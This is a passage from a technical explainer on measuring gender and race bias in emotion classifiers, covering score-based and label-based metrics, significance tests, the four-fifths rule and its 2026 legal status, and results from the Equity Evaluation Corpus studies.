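The rates in the table hold only for a threshold of 0.5. If the developer of the detector in set B raised the threshold to 0.8, all the men's sentences and none of the women's would get the label joy. Chen and Wu (2020), in *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification*, criticize methods that train a classifier to have equal rates at one threshold, because the equality can disappear when the threshold changes. Identical score distributions guarantee equal rates at every threshold. Chen and Wu also derive a limit on the rate difference when the distributions are only similar. For example, if the densities of the two groups' scores never differ by more than 0.2, the rate difference is at most 0.10 at a threshold of 0.5 and at most 0.02 at a threshold of 0.9.

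The Wasserstein distance sums up all thresholds in one number. Let $R_a(t)$ be the share of the men's sentences that score above a threshold $t$, and $R_b(t)$ the share of the women's. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* proves that

$$W_1=\int_0^1\left|R_a(t)-R_b(t)\right|dt$$

The proof has four steps:

1. On a line, matching scores by rank costs the least. If a low score went to a high position and a high score to a low one, exchanging their destinations would never increase the total distance. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the average horizontal gap between scores of equal rank.
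2. Draw a curve for each group, with the score on the horizontal axis and the share of the group at or below that score on the vertical axis. The horizontal gaps from step 1, taken at every height, fill the area between the two curves.
3. Vertical strips fill the same area. The strip at score $t$ is as tall as the difference between the shares of the two groups at or below $t$.
4. The share above $t$ is 1 minus the share at or below $t$, so the height of the strip is also the absolute rate difference at threshold $t$. Thresholds run from 0 to 1, so adding up the strips gives the average over all of them.

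In set B the rate difference is 1 for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.95 and zero for all others, so its average is 0.30. The distance is zero only if the two groups have identical score distributions. According to the paper, the distance also equals the share of labels that would change, averaged over all thresholds, if a developer moved one group's scores onto the other's by rank.

The identity from the previous section says that one pair's score gap is the share of thresholds at which its labels differ. Averaging it over many pairs shows that the mean absolute gap is the average flip rate. Leaving the signs in place shows that the mean signed gap is the average signed rate difference. Each measure based on scores therefore has a counterpart based on labels:

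| Calculated from the scores | Average over all thresholds of |
|---|---|
| Mean signed gap | Signed rate difference |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | Absolute rate difference |
| Mean absolute gap | Flip rate |

Since the rate difference can't exceed the flip rate at any threshold, the three measures always come in the same order:

$$|\text{mean signed gap}| \le W_1 \le \text{mean absolute gap}$$

Two pairs are enough to make all three differ. Suppose the scores in one pair are 0.2 for the man and 0.6 for the woman, and the scores in the other are 0.8 for the man and 0.4 for the woman.

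| Threshold | Men's rate | Women's rate | Rate difference | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |

Each row covers a fifth of all thresholds, and all three measures are zero at the thresholds outside these rows. Averaged over all thresholds, the signed rate difference is zero, the absolute difference is 0.2 and the flip rate is 0.4. Women get the label more often at low thresholds and men at high ones. *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores* recommends reporting a distance like the absolute difference in two parts, one for the thresholds that favor each group. Here each part is 0.1.

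The same paper extends the identity to error rates. Among texts that express joy, the share above the threshold is the true positive rate, so the Wasserstein distance for those texts equals the average difference in true positive rates. For texts without joy, it equals the average difference in false positive rates. Both calculations need correct labels, but paired tests don't. The paper also proves that the difference between two groups' average scores can't exceed the Wasserstein distance, whether for all texts or for either subset.

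Choosing to give every threshold equal weight makes the result depend on how the detector spreads its scores. Lowering the temperature of the example detector from 1 to 0.1 would raise the distance in set A from 0.02 to about 0.20 and cut it in set B from 0.30 to 0.002, even though no label at the 0.5 threshold would change. A developer could hide a bias by stretching the parts of the scale where the groups are similar and shrinking the rest.

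*Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures* therefore proposes a second version, which draws the threshold at random from the scores that occur. Rescaling the scores does not change the result as long as their order stays the same, so detectors with different scales can be compared. In set A, half of the draws give a threshold of 0.49, where the rate difference is 1, and the other half give 0.51, where it is 0 because no sentence scores higher, so the result is 0.5. The result is also 0.5 in set B. Because this version uses only the ranks of the scores, it treats a gap of 0.02 like one of 0.30 if every man's score is above every woman's in both cases.

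### How far scores and labels can diverge

Sets A and B are the two cases in a general proof from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness for small groups. The paper compares the difference between two groups' average scores with the difference between their label rates at a threshold of 0.5, and proves that these two measures can differ by any amount less than 1.

In the proof, one group's scores cluster narrowly around $0.5+\kappa$, just above the threshold, and the other group's cluster narrowly around $0.5-\kappa$, just below it. The average scores differ by about $2\kappa$ and the rates by about 1, so the disagreement is about $1-2\kappa$. In Set A, $\kappa = 0.01$ and the disagreement is 0.98. Making $\kappa$ smaller brings the disagreement as close to 1 as desired.

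The paper uses sets A and B to show that no single constant converts score gaps into rate differences. Set A would need a factor of 50 to turn its gap of 0.02 into its rate difference of 1. The same factor would turn set B's gap of 0.30 into 15, but set B's rate difference is zero.

The two measures can diverge less in the direction of set B, where the rates match but the average scores differ. If two equally large groups have the same rate at a threshold of 0.5, each score above the threshold in one group can be paired with a score above it in the other, and the scores below can be paired the same way. Paired scores differ by at most 0.5, so the averages do too. A score gap above 0.5 therefore always comes with some difference in rates, whereas a tiny score gap can accompany the largest possible rate difference.

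The paper's interest in the problem is practical. Developers who want to train a classifier to be fair need a measure that responds to small changes in the model, and labels usually don't respond at all. Average scores do, but they may push the model towards the wrong goal. Its solution replaces the sharp threshold with a steep S-shaped curve:

$$\text{soft label} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-0.5)/\tau}}$$

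Here $s$ is the score and $\tau$ sets the curve's steepness. Scores well above 0.5 count as almost 1, scores well below it as almost 0, and scores near it as values in between. With $\tau = 0.002$, the average soft labels differ by 0.99 in set A and by almost 0 in set B, close to the real rate differences. The paper proves that the error shrinks in proportion to $\tau$ as long as the scores are not concentrated at the threshold.

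### Testing for chance

A researcher who finds a mean signed gap of 0.02 in a sample of sentences still has to ask whether other sentences would show it too. The paired t-test compares the mean signed gap $\bar d$ with how much the gaps vary:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. In set A all the gaps are identical, which never happens in real data, so $s_d$ is zero and $t$ is undefined. If the ten gaps instead alternated between 0.01 and 0.03, the mean would still be 0.02, the standard deviation would be 0.0105 and $t$ would be 6.0. If the true mean gap were zero and the gaps followed a bell curve, a $t$ at least this far from zero would occur in about 2 of every 10,000 samples. In set C $t$ is zero because the test uses the mean signed gap, in which positive and negative gaps cancel.

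Pairing makes the test more sensitive to small gaps. Joy scores may range from 0.1 for a sentence about a funeral to 0.9 for one about a wedding, and that variation could hide a gap of 0.02 between two unrelated groups of sentences. Subtracting one score from the other within each pair removes this variation.

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. A mean gap of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives $t = 0.16$ with 10 pairs and $t = 5$ with 10,000. Researchers can easily make 10,000 pairs by inserting names into a few sentence patterns, but these pairs resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent pairs would, and the test doesn't account for this.

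For labels, the corresponding test is McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores pairs with matching labels and asks whether the flips favor one group. If gender made no difference to the rates, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The usual statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_m-n_w)^2}{n_m+n_w}$$

With few flips, calculating the coin-toss probability directly is better. All ten flips in set A favor men. The probability that ten coin tosses all land on the same side is 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.002. Set B has no flips to test.

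In set C, five flips go each way, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 1. The test compares the two group rates and does not measure how often labels flip. A detector that changed every label would pass as long as the changes balanced.

Suppose 1,000 pairs contain 15 flips in favor of men and 5 in favor of women, and the men's sentences get the label joy 510 times and the women's 500, a rate difference of 0.01. A test that treated them as two separate groups of 1,000 sentences would show no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.65. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.04, because a 15-to-5 split is fairly unlikely in 20 coin tosses.

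### Noise and the baseline within one group

Replacing "man" with "woman" changes more than the gender. The new word may be rarer or appear in different phrases in the training texts, or a language model may split it into a different number of tokens. Each difference can change the score slightly, even in a system that always gives the same output for the same input.

If such effects push the score up in some sentences and down in others, they cancel in the mean signed gap, which approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. They can't cancel in the mean absolute gap, where every movement counts as positive. If the gaps follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the expected mean absolute gap is

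$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

If the gaps between paired scores are only normally distributed noise around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean absolute gap will be about 0.04 whether the test has 100 pairs or a million. A mean absolute gap of 0.04 between sentences about men and women is therefore not evidence of gender bias on its own. The flip rate has the same problem, because noise can move a score across the threshold and change the predicted label.

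Swaps within one group show how much of the gap comes from noise. A researcher replaces one man's name with another man's name, or "my sister" with "my aunt", and calculates the same measure. If swaps between men's names also give a mean absolute gap of 0.04, the detector reacts to names in general and the test has found nothing specific to gender. If they give 0.01, this noise doesn't explain most of the 0.04. The comparison is fair only if words swapped within a group differ in frequency, length and other features unrelated to gender about as much as words swapped across groups do. Comparing a swap between two common male names with a swap from a common male name to a rare female name would understate the noise.

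How to interpret the result for set C depends on the baseline. If swapping one man's name for another also flips every label, the detector is merely unstable. If these swaps hardly change the scores, the detector responds to gender, but in opposite directions in different sentences.

Subtracting the baseline doesn't give the size of the bias, however. Suppose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the detector also scores every man's sentence 0.02 higher. The mean absolute gap rises only from 0.040 to 0.043, so subtraction would leave 0.003, while the mean signed gap would equal the true shift of 0.02. The mean absolute gap is most useful for finding effects whose direction varies, and the mean signed gap is better for a steady shift.

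### Where the 0.80 cut-off comes from

Researchers often treat a demographic parity ratio below 0.80 as a sign of bias. This threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines for hiring tests (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. For example, if an employer hires 50% of male applicants, a rate below 40% for women would generally count as such evidence.

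Under the guidelines, 0.80 is not a strict boundary. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a ratio below 0.80 may not count if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Regoli and colleagues remark that people who use the rule often overlook these caveats. The caveats also matter in bias tests. If 4 of 10 sentences about men and 3 of 10 about women get the label joy, the ratio is 0.75 and the detector fails because of a single sentence. If the rates are 50% and 45% in 100,000 pairs, the ratio is 0.90 and the detector passes, although the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

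*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* goes further and describes the rule as lacking a statistical basis, so that it can miss real disparities and indicate ones that don't exist. Its own measure counts only the part of a difference that sampling error could not explain. If a rate difference of 0.15 has a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.26, it counts as 0.04, and if the interval includes zero, it counts as zero. As a result, the measure often misses real differences in small groups. In an experiment with a built-in gap of 0.15 in true positive rates, a significance test detected the gap in 23% of groups designed around 10 examples, 52% of those designed around 30 and 97% of those designed around 150.

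The legal standing of the rule has weakened. The EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the guidelines in 1978 to enforce the ban on disparate impact, meaning practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department published an Office of Legal Counsel opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concludes that the guidelines, which were still in effect, are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent and so pressure employers to make decisions based on race. The opinion is the government's legal view, not a court ruling.

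The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal staff, effective July 31, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 on withdrawing its interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027, and said that this would not affect how other agencies used them. The proposed withdrawal has gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers could still face claims without the guidelines because liability for disparate impact does not depend on them, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out.

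This weakens the case for treating 0.80 as an established standard in emotion detection, though it doesn't change the ratio as a measure. The agencies chose 0.80 as a rule of thumb for deciding which hiring procedures to examine, and it never had legal force in emotion detection.

### New York's rate above the median

The four-fifths rule needs a yes-or-no outcome, but many hiring tools produce scores. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have such tools audited for bias every year and publish the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, which have applied since July 5, 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

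DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the ratio of selection rates used in the four-fifths rule for tools that select candidates or sort them into classes. For tools that give scores, the ratio uses each group's "scoring rate", the share of its members who score above the median for all candidates. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest group's rate. In the department's example, an employer scores candidates for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the women's ratio is 0.82. The rules require auditors to calculate these ratios but set no minimum that a tool must reach.

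Using the median means that the auditor doesn't have to know which threshold the employer applies, and that about half of all candidates always count as high scorers unless many have the same score. Applied to emotion scores, the method changes the verdict on set B:

| | Median of all 20 scores | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.50 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
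| Set B | 0.80 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Set C | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, set B had a ratio of 1. When the threshold is set B's median, 0.80, the ratio falls to 0 because the median lies between the men's scores and the women's. The method therefore reveals a large difference that the detector's labels don't show. But it uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same result for set A, where the gap is only 0.02. It also can't reveal differences that leave everyone on the same side of the median.

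Auditors must also calculate the ratios for combinations of sex and ethnicity, which can make the groups very small. In the department's example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men scored above the median. Their rate of 75% ties with that of the 16 Hispanic men as the highest. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4% of the 168 candidates. If the fourth man had also scored above the median, his group's rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75 even though their own rate stayed the same.

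## Template sentences scored by 219 systems

The first large trial of the mean signed gap and the paired t-test on emotion scores took place in 2018. That year's SemEval competition included a task called *Affect in Tweets*, in which teams built systems to predict how strongly the writer of a tweet felt a given emotion. Kiritchenko and Mohammad gave the teams a second set of sentences to score and told them only that its origin was unknown. After the competition, the teams learned that the second set was a test for gender and race bias.

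Fifty teams sent in 219 submissions, each predicting anger, fear, joy, sadness or valence (how positive the writer feels). All the scores are predicted strengths from 0 to 1, not class probabilities.

### The sentences and the comparisons

The second test set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 short English sentences that Kiritchenko and Mohammad generated from 11 templates. Seven templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was [emotion word]", have slots for a person and an emotion word. The other four, such as "[Person] has two children", have no emotion word.

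The person slot takes 60 values. Forty are first names, ten each for African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. The other 20 are noun phrases in ten matching pairs, such as "my mom" and "my dad". The emotion words came from *Roget's Thesaurus* and vary in strength, from "annoyed" to "furious". Each emotional template takes 20 of these words, which gives 60 × 20 = 1,200 sentences. Each neutral template gives 60.

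Kiritchenko and Mohammad explain in their slides why they avoided real tweets, although these would have been more natural. Tweets that differ in only one gender or race word are hard to find. Swapping a name in a real tweet often produces an odd sentence, because other pronouns refer to the same person or the name belongs to a celebrity.

Systems in the competition had to infer the emotional state of the tweet's writer, and the person in a template's slot is never the writer. Equal scores are therefore a reasonable standard, even for the pair of sentences about the devastated daughter and son.

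Seven templates with 20 emotion words each, plus four neutral templates, give 144 sentence frames. For gender, each frame provides 11 comparisons. Ten compare the scores for the two noun phrases in a pair, and the last compares the average score for the 20 women's names with the average for the 20 men's names. Each submission therefore has 11 × 144 = 1,584 gender comparisons. For race, each frame provides one comparison, between the average scores for the 20 African American names and the 20 European American names, so each submission has 144 race comparisons.

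Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran two paired t-tests on each submission, one for gender and one for race, or 438 in total. At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 22 of these would be significant by chance even if no system were biased. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing 0.05 by 438, and counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below about 0.00011.

### Which group scored higher

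Most submissions failed the test. The table shows how many scored each group significantly higher.

| Predicted score | Women higher | Men higher | Neither | African American names higher | European American names higher | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
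| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

Kiritchenko and Mohammad report that 75% to 86% of submissions consistently scored one gender higher. The share was 86% for valence and ranged from 73% to 76% across the four emotions, which they round to 75%. For race, 76% to 92% of submissions consistently scored one group higher.

More systems gave higher scores to women than to men for anger, joy and valence, while the reverse was true for fear. Kiritchenko and Mohammad relate this to stereotypes that women are more emotional and that situations involving men are more frightening. The stereotype about women fits only part of the result, since the systems split almost evenly on sadness. The race results were more uniform, with most systems giving African American names higher scores for anger, fear and sadness, and European American names higher scores for joy and valence. This matches a stereotype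 that links African Americans with negative emotions.

In submissions with a significant difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. This average covers only pairs whose gap went in a given direction, so the mean signed gap over all pairs must have been smaller. The largest gap for a single pair was 0.34.

In some systems, the gender gap also varied widely from one sentence to the next. In one system, the most positive and most negative gaps were 0.57 apart. Since no gap exceeded 0.34 in either direction, this system must have scored a woman at least 0.23 higher in one comparison and a man at least 0.23 higher in another.

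For race, the distance was never more than 0.15. Every race comparison uses averages over 20 names, while most gender comparisons swap a single phrase. If each name moves the score up or down at random, averaging over 20 names reduces these movements to about 22% of their original size. The race result therefore doesn't show that the systems were less sensitive to race than to gender.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad also tested their own simple baseline system, which learned only from the individual words in the competition's training tweets. Its race gaps were tiny, with a spread of less than 0.002, and it scored sentences with European American names slightly higher for all four emotions. Most submissions scored those sentences lower for anger, fear and sadness, so their race bias probably came from other resources, such as word embeddings (numerical representations of words learned from large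 text collections). Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not test this, and they note that the learning method can also strengthen, reverse or hide a bias in the training data.

### Why "not significant" did not mean stable

About a quarter of the submissions showed no significant gender difference, and it would be natural to regard them as the fair ones. The average gaps for anger suggest otherwise:

| Result of the gender test for anger | Submissions | Average gap where the woman scored higher | Average gap where the man scored higher |
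|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | 12 | +0.042 | −0.043 |
| Women significantly higher | 21 | +0.019 | −0.014 |
| Men significantly higher | 13 | +0.010 | −0.017 |

In the 12 submissions that passed, changing the gender moved the anger score by about 0.04, more than twice as much as in the 21 that favored women. Those 12 passed because their scores moved in both directions and the changes canceled out in the mean, as in the made-up set C from the previous section. The same happened with fear, joy and sadness, where the submissions that passed had average gaps of 0.040 to 0.049 in each direction.

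Large gaps in both directions also make a steady bias harder to detect with a t-test. With 1,584 comparisons and a cut-off of 0.00011, the mean signed gap must be at least 0.097 standard deviations from zero to be significant. If the gaps follow a bell curve, a system with a mean absolute gap of 0.042 has a standard deviation of about 0.053, so its mean signed gap must reach 0.005. A system with a mean absolute gap of 0.017 needs a mean signed gap of only 0.002. If both systems scored women 0.004 higher on average, the test would detect the bias only in the second.

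This may explain why most of the submissions that passed the gender test did badly in the competition. Three of the five most accurate anger systems showed no significant gender difference, but for each of the other scores, at most one of the top five passed. The most accurate systems generally had a smaller spread of gaps, so the test could detect a slight but consistent preference. Systems of medium to low accuracy reacted more strongly to gender words.

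A system can pass the t-test because it really is stable. Three valence submissions showed no significant race difference, and their average gaps were only +0.001 and −0.002. But the t-test alone gives the same result for these three as for the 12 anger submissions with gaps of 0.04. The mean absolute gap would have distinguished the two groups.

It is less clear whether the 12 anger submissions were sensitive to gender in particular or to any change of wording. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not report a baseline within one gender, such as the gap between "my sister" and "my aunt". The corpus contains the sentences needed for this comparison, so anyone with a system's predictions can calculate the baseline without new test data.

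### Sentences without emotion words

Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender test using only the four neutral templates. Of the 219 submissions, 29 showed a significant difference, compared with 167 on the full corpus. Much of this drop comes from the smaller number of comparisons, 44 instead of 1,584, which makes the test far less sensitive. To be significant, the mean gap now has to be about 0.64 standard deviations from zero, more than six times as far as before.

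On neutral sentences, however, the average gaps in the significant groups tended to be larger than on the full corpus. Among submissions that scored women higher on fear, the average gap was 0.038 on neutral sentences and 0.019 on all sentences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad take this as a sign that gender words can matter more when a sentence contains no emotion word. This is plausible, since a sentence like "I saw my sister in the market" gives a system few other cues.

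But most of the increase could come from the way the groups were formed. Only two fear submissions scored women significantly higher on neutral sentences, compared with 12 on the full corpus. With so few comparisons, a submission needs a large and steady gap to reach significance at all, so those that do will have larger gaps on average. The averages over all submissions, which don't depend on this selection, hardly changed:

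| Predicted score | Woman higher, all sentences | Woman higher, neutral only | Man higher, all sentences | Man higher, neutral only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Fear | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| Joy | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Sadness | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Valence | 0.020 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 0.017 |

Only valence rises clearly in both directions, by 0.003 to 0.005, so the evidence for a stronger effect on neutral sentences is weak for the four emotions.

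### What the study leaves open

The competition included classification tasks, but the bias analysis used only the predicted strengths, so it did not count label flips. The published gaps are not enough to estimate how many flips there would have been.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad say that the practical effect of a consistent gap of up to 3% depends on the application. One of their examples of harm is a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. If such a system sorts 1,000 complaints by anger and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a gap of 0.03 moves a complaint by about 30 places. If half of the scores lie between 0.6 and 0.7, the same gap moves a complaint in that range by about 150 places. Real messages may contain several gender words, which could make the gap larger than in a template with one.

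Another limitation is that all 144 race comparisons use the same 40 names, some of which are also ordinary words, such as "Ebony", "Jasmine" and "Frank". A name that shifts the score for a reason unrelated to race can do so in every frame. A significant result may therefore not hold for other names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), which uses its own collection of 211 short biographies, chose names more systematically. It started from the most frequent first names in US voter records and kept the 200 that a language model associates most distinctly with one of five ethnic groups.

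*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey of bias tests, notes that results on the Equity Evaluation Corpus are highly sensitive to small changes in template wording. It also criticizes the corpus for its small number of templates, its artificial sentences and its restriction to two genders. Kiritchenko and Mohammad presented the corpus as only one of several ways to look for bias.

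Using first names such as "Amanda" does avoid a problem that affects templates that state a person's race. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) tested language models on sentences about people such as a "White cartoonist" or an "Asian cartoonist". The models misclassified positive and neutral sentences as negative unusually often when the sentences mentioned White people. Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that this is an artifact. American writers usually mention race only for people who aren't White, so models have rarely seen phrases like "White cartoonist" in training.

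### The corpus on newer models

The same survey also tested several ready-made classifiers on the corpus. A sentiment model based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, scored sentences about women as more positive than sentences about men, by about 0.04, and sentences with European American names as more positive than those with African American names, by about 0.03. Both differences were statistically significant and in the same direction as in most of the 2018 valence submissions. Their sizes are harder to compare, because this model was trained to separate positive from negative texts and its score is probably a class probability rather than a measure of sentiment strength.

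A classifier of "regard", meaning how favorably a text portrays a person, showed gaps of about 0.02 for both gender and race. Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, showed no reliable gap. According to the survey, these results matter in practice because researchers often use such classifiers to judge whether another model's writing is biased, and a sentiment gap of 0.04 in the classifier itself could be mistaken for bias in the writing.

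In *No LLM is Free From Bias*, Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) gave all 8,640 sentences in the corpus to four small open chat models and asked for the intensity of the emotion as a number from 1 to 100. The answers are ratings of strength, like those in the 2018 study, but on a scale 100 times as large. The table shows the average rating for women minus the average for men.

| Model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
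|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | −3.48 | −0.80 | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Phi-3.5 | +0.06 | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Mistral 7B | +1.23 | +1.55 | +1.21 | +0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +1.95 | +3.33 | +0.88 | +1.75 |

Kumar and colleagues write that all the models gave women slightly higher intensities, but their figures show that TinyLlama rated men higher on anger, fear and sadness. Most of its gender gap on anger comes from sentences with the word "displeasing", where its average was 67 for men and 43 for women. Without that word, the gap shrinks from 3.48 to 1.24. The same word accounts for most of its race gap on anger, with averages of 80 for European American names and 44 for African American ones. A few stray answers far above 100 could have caused both differences.

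The other three models rated women higher on fear, whereas most of the 2018 systems rated men higher. Differences by race followed no common pattern. Mistral rated European American names higher on all four emotions, and Phi rated African American names slightly higher on all four. Llama rated African American names higher on anger and fear but lower on joy and sadness.

Gaps in opposite directions for different words also cancel in these averages. Llama's sadness ratings were 8.65 points higher for women in sentences with "grim" and 4.72 points higher for men in sentences with "serious", but averaged over ten sadness words, they were only 1.75 points higher for women.

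Some of this variation must be chance. Kumar and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, so the same sentence could get a different number each time, and they report no significance test. Each gender has 90 sentences with "grim". If the answers to sentences like these have a standard deviation of 20 points, random variation would give the gap for one word a standard error of about 3 points, and the gap for a whole emotion one of about 0.9. On that assumption, Llama's fear gap of 3.33 is unlikely to be chance, but most of the other gaps in the table could be. The largest of the four models has 8 billion parameters, so the results are limited evidence about the much larger chat models that most people use in 2026.

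For comparison, the blog post *Sentiment and Bias* ran five public sentiment classifiers on the corpus and counted only their labels. One of them, trained on film reviews, labeled 40% of the anger sentences with African American names positive, compared with 34% of those with European American names, a ratio of 0.83. Another labeled 9% and 10% positive, respectively. Both classifiers labeled all 1,400 joy sentences positive, so the two groups have identical rates for joy, even if the scores differ.

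## Four classifiers tested on both labels and scores

Kadan and colleagues trained four emotion classifiers and, unlike the 2018 competition study, measured bias in both labels and scores. In most cases the labels looked unbiased, even where the scores differed significantly. Their tables also include cases where the labels differ a lot but the scores barely differ. Many of these cases are based on a few sentences and on a way of calculating score gaps that can hide a change of label.

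### The classifiers

The four classifiers are based on BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5, language models from 2018 to 2020 that are old and small by 2026 standards. Each has about 335 to 360 million parameters, roughly a third as many as TinyLlama, the smallest chat model in the previous section.

Kadan and colleagues gave each model a final layer with four outputs and a softmax, so the scores are class probabilities, not predicted strengths. They trained each model on 8,566 tweets from the 2018 competition, each labeled anger, fear, joy or sadness, and kept another 1,464 for validation. In *Textual Affect*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, Kadan (2023) explains that they left out surprise and disgust because almost all the available training and test collections cover only the other four emotions.

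The article doesn't report how accurate the classifiers are. It also gives results for only one trained version of each, so some of the differences between the classifiers may come from chance in training. BERT's learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, was also ten times as high as that of the others.

### Three sets of pairs

| Set | Gender | Race | Religion |
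|---|---|---|---|
| EEC | 1,400 pairs | 2,800 pairs | none |
| BITS | 120 sentences per group | 72 pairs | none |
| CSP | 263 pairs | 566 pairs | 104 sentences per group |

EEC is the Equity Evaluation Corpus without its neutral sentences. The number of gender pairs matches its 140 emotional sentence frames times ten pairs of noun phrases, and the number of race pairs matches the same frames times 20 pairs of names. Both totals therefore come from a small number of distinct swaps.

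BITS, the Bias Identification Test in Sentiments, also consists of short template sentences with an emotion word. It was developed for research on bias against people with disabilities. It covers three gender groups (men, women and non-binary people), which gives three comparisons.

The Crowdsourced Stereotype Pairs (CSP) contain sentences written by crowd workers, and most of the published examples have no emotion word. Many of the original pairs differed in more than the group they named. In one pair, the first sentence said that African Americans are not very ambitious, and the second said that European Americans are. Kadan and colleagues edited such pairs by hand. They turned this one into two pairs, one with "not" in both sentences and one without it. For religion, each sentence has a Christian, a Muslim and a Jewish version.

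The edited pairs are more varied than templates, but the swaps are less controlled. The preprint by Kadan and colleagues lists "Christian saw certain signs from God in the stars", which was labeled joy, and the same sentence with "Muslim", which was labeled fear. But "Christian" can be a first name here, and the swap makes the sentence ungrammatical. In another pair, a well-spoken young man is called Jake (joy) or Raven (sadness), but a raven is also a bird. Some pairs say that a man loves fried chicken because he is white or because he is black. Only the second version repeats a familiar racist stereotype, so readers could reasonably disagree about whether both writers express the same feeling.

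### Four measures

There are five comparisons for gender, three for race and three for religion. With four emotions and four classifiers, that makes 176 results, each with four measures:

- the demographic parity ratio, which counts as bias if it is below 0.80
- the average absolute score gap
- the p-value of a paired t-test on the scores, which counts as significant if it is below 0.05
- the average confidence score, which compares the two scores in each pair by division

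The last of these is new here. If $a_i$ is the score of the first group's sentence in pair $i$ and $b_i$ that of the second group's, then

$$\text{average confidence score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{a_i}{b_i}\right)$$

A positive value is supposed to mean that the second group gets higher scores, and a negative value that the first group does. If the scores are 0.72 and 0.80 in every pair, the result is 1 − 0.9 = 0.10.

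### Where the scores differ and the labels don't

GPT-2's result for sadness in the EEC gender pairs is the clearest example of the main finding. The parity ratio is 0.985, close to equality, and the average score gap is only 0.011, but the t-test's p-value is 4.5 × 10⁻²⁹. If GPT-2 labeled about a quarter of each group's 1,400 sentences sadness, a ratio of 0.985 would mean a difference of about five labels. The average confidence score is −0.012, so men's sentences got slightly higher scores. Ignoring the sign, this is about as large as the average gap, which suggests that most of the gaps went the same way and helps to explain the very low p-value.

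The next table counts the results below each cut-off. Its last column averages the published score gaps.

| Pairs | Results | Ratio below 0.80 | p below 0.05 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, EEC | 16 | 0 | 12 | 0.016 |
| Gender, BITS | 48 | 0 | 20 | 0.021 |
| Gender, CSP | 16 | 2 | 4 | 0.067 |
| Race, EEC | 16 | 0 | 9 | 0.039 |
| Race, BITS | 16 | 0 | 4 | 0.016 |
| Race, CSP | 16 | 3 | 11 | 0.081 |
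| Religion, CSP | 48 | 21 | 17 | 0.087 |
| Total | 176 | 26 | 77 | |

In 67 of the 176 results, the scores differ significantly but the ratio is at least 0.80. In 16, the ratio is below 0.80 but the scores do not differ significantly. Both measures indicate bias in 10, and neither does in 83.

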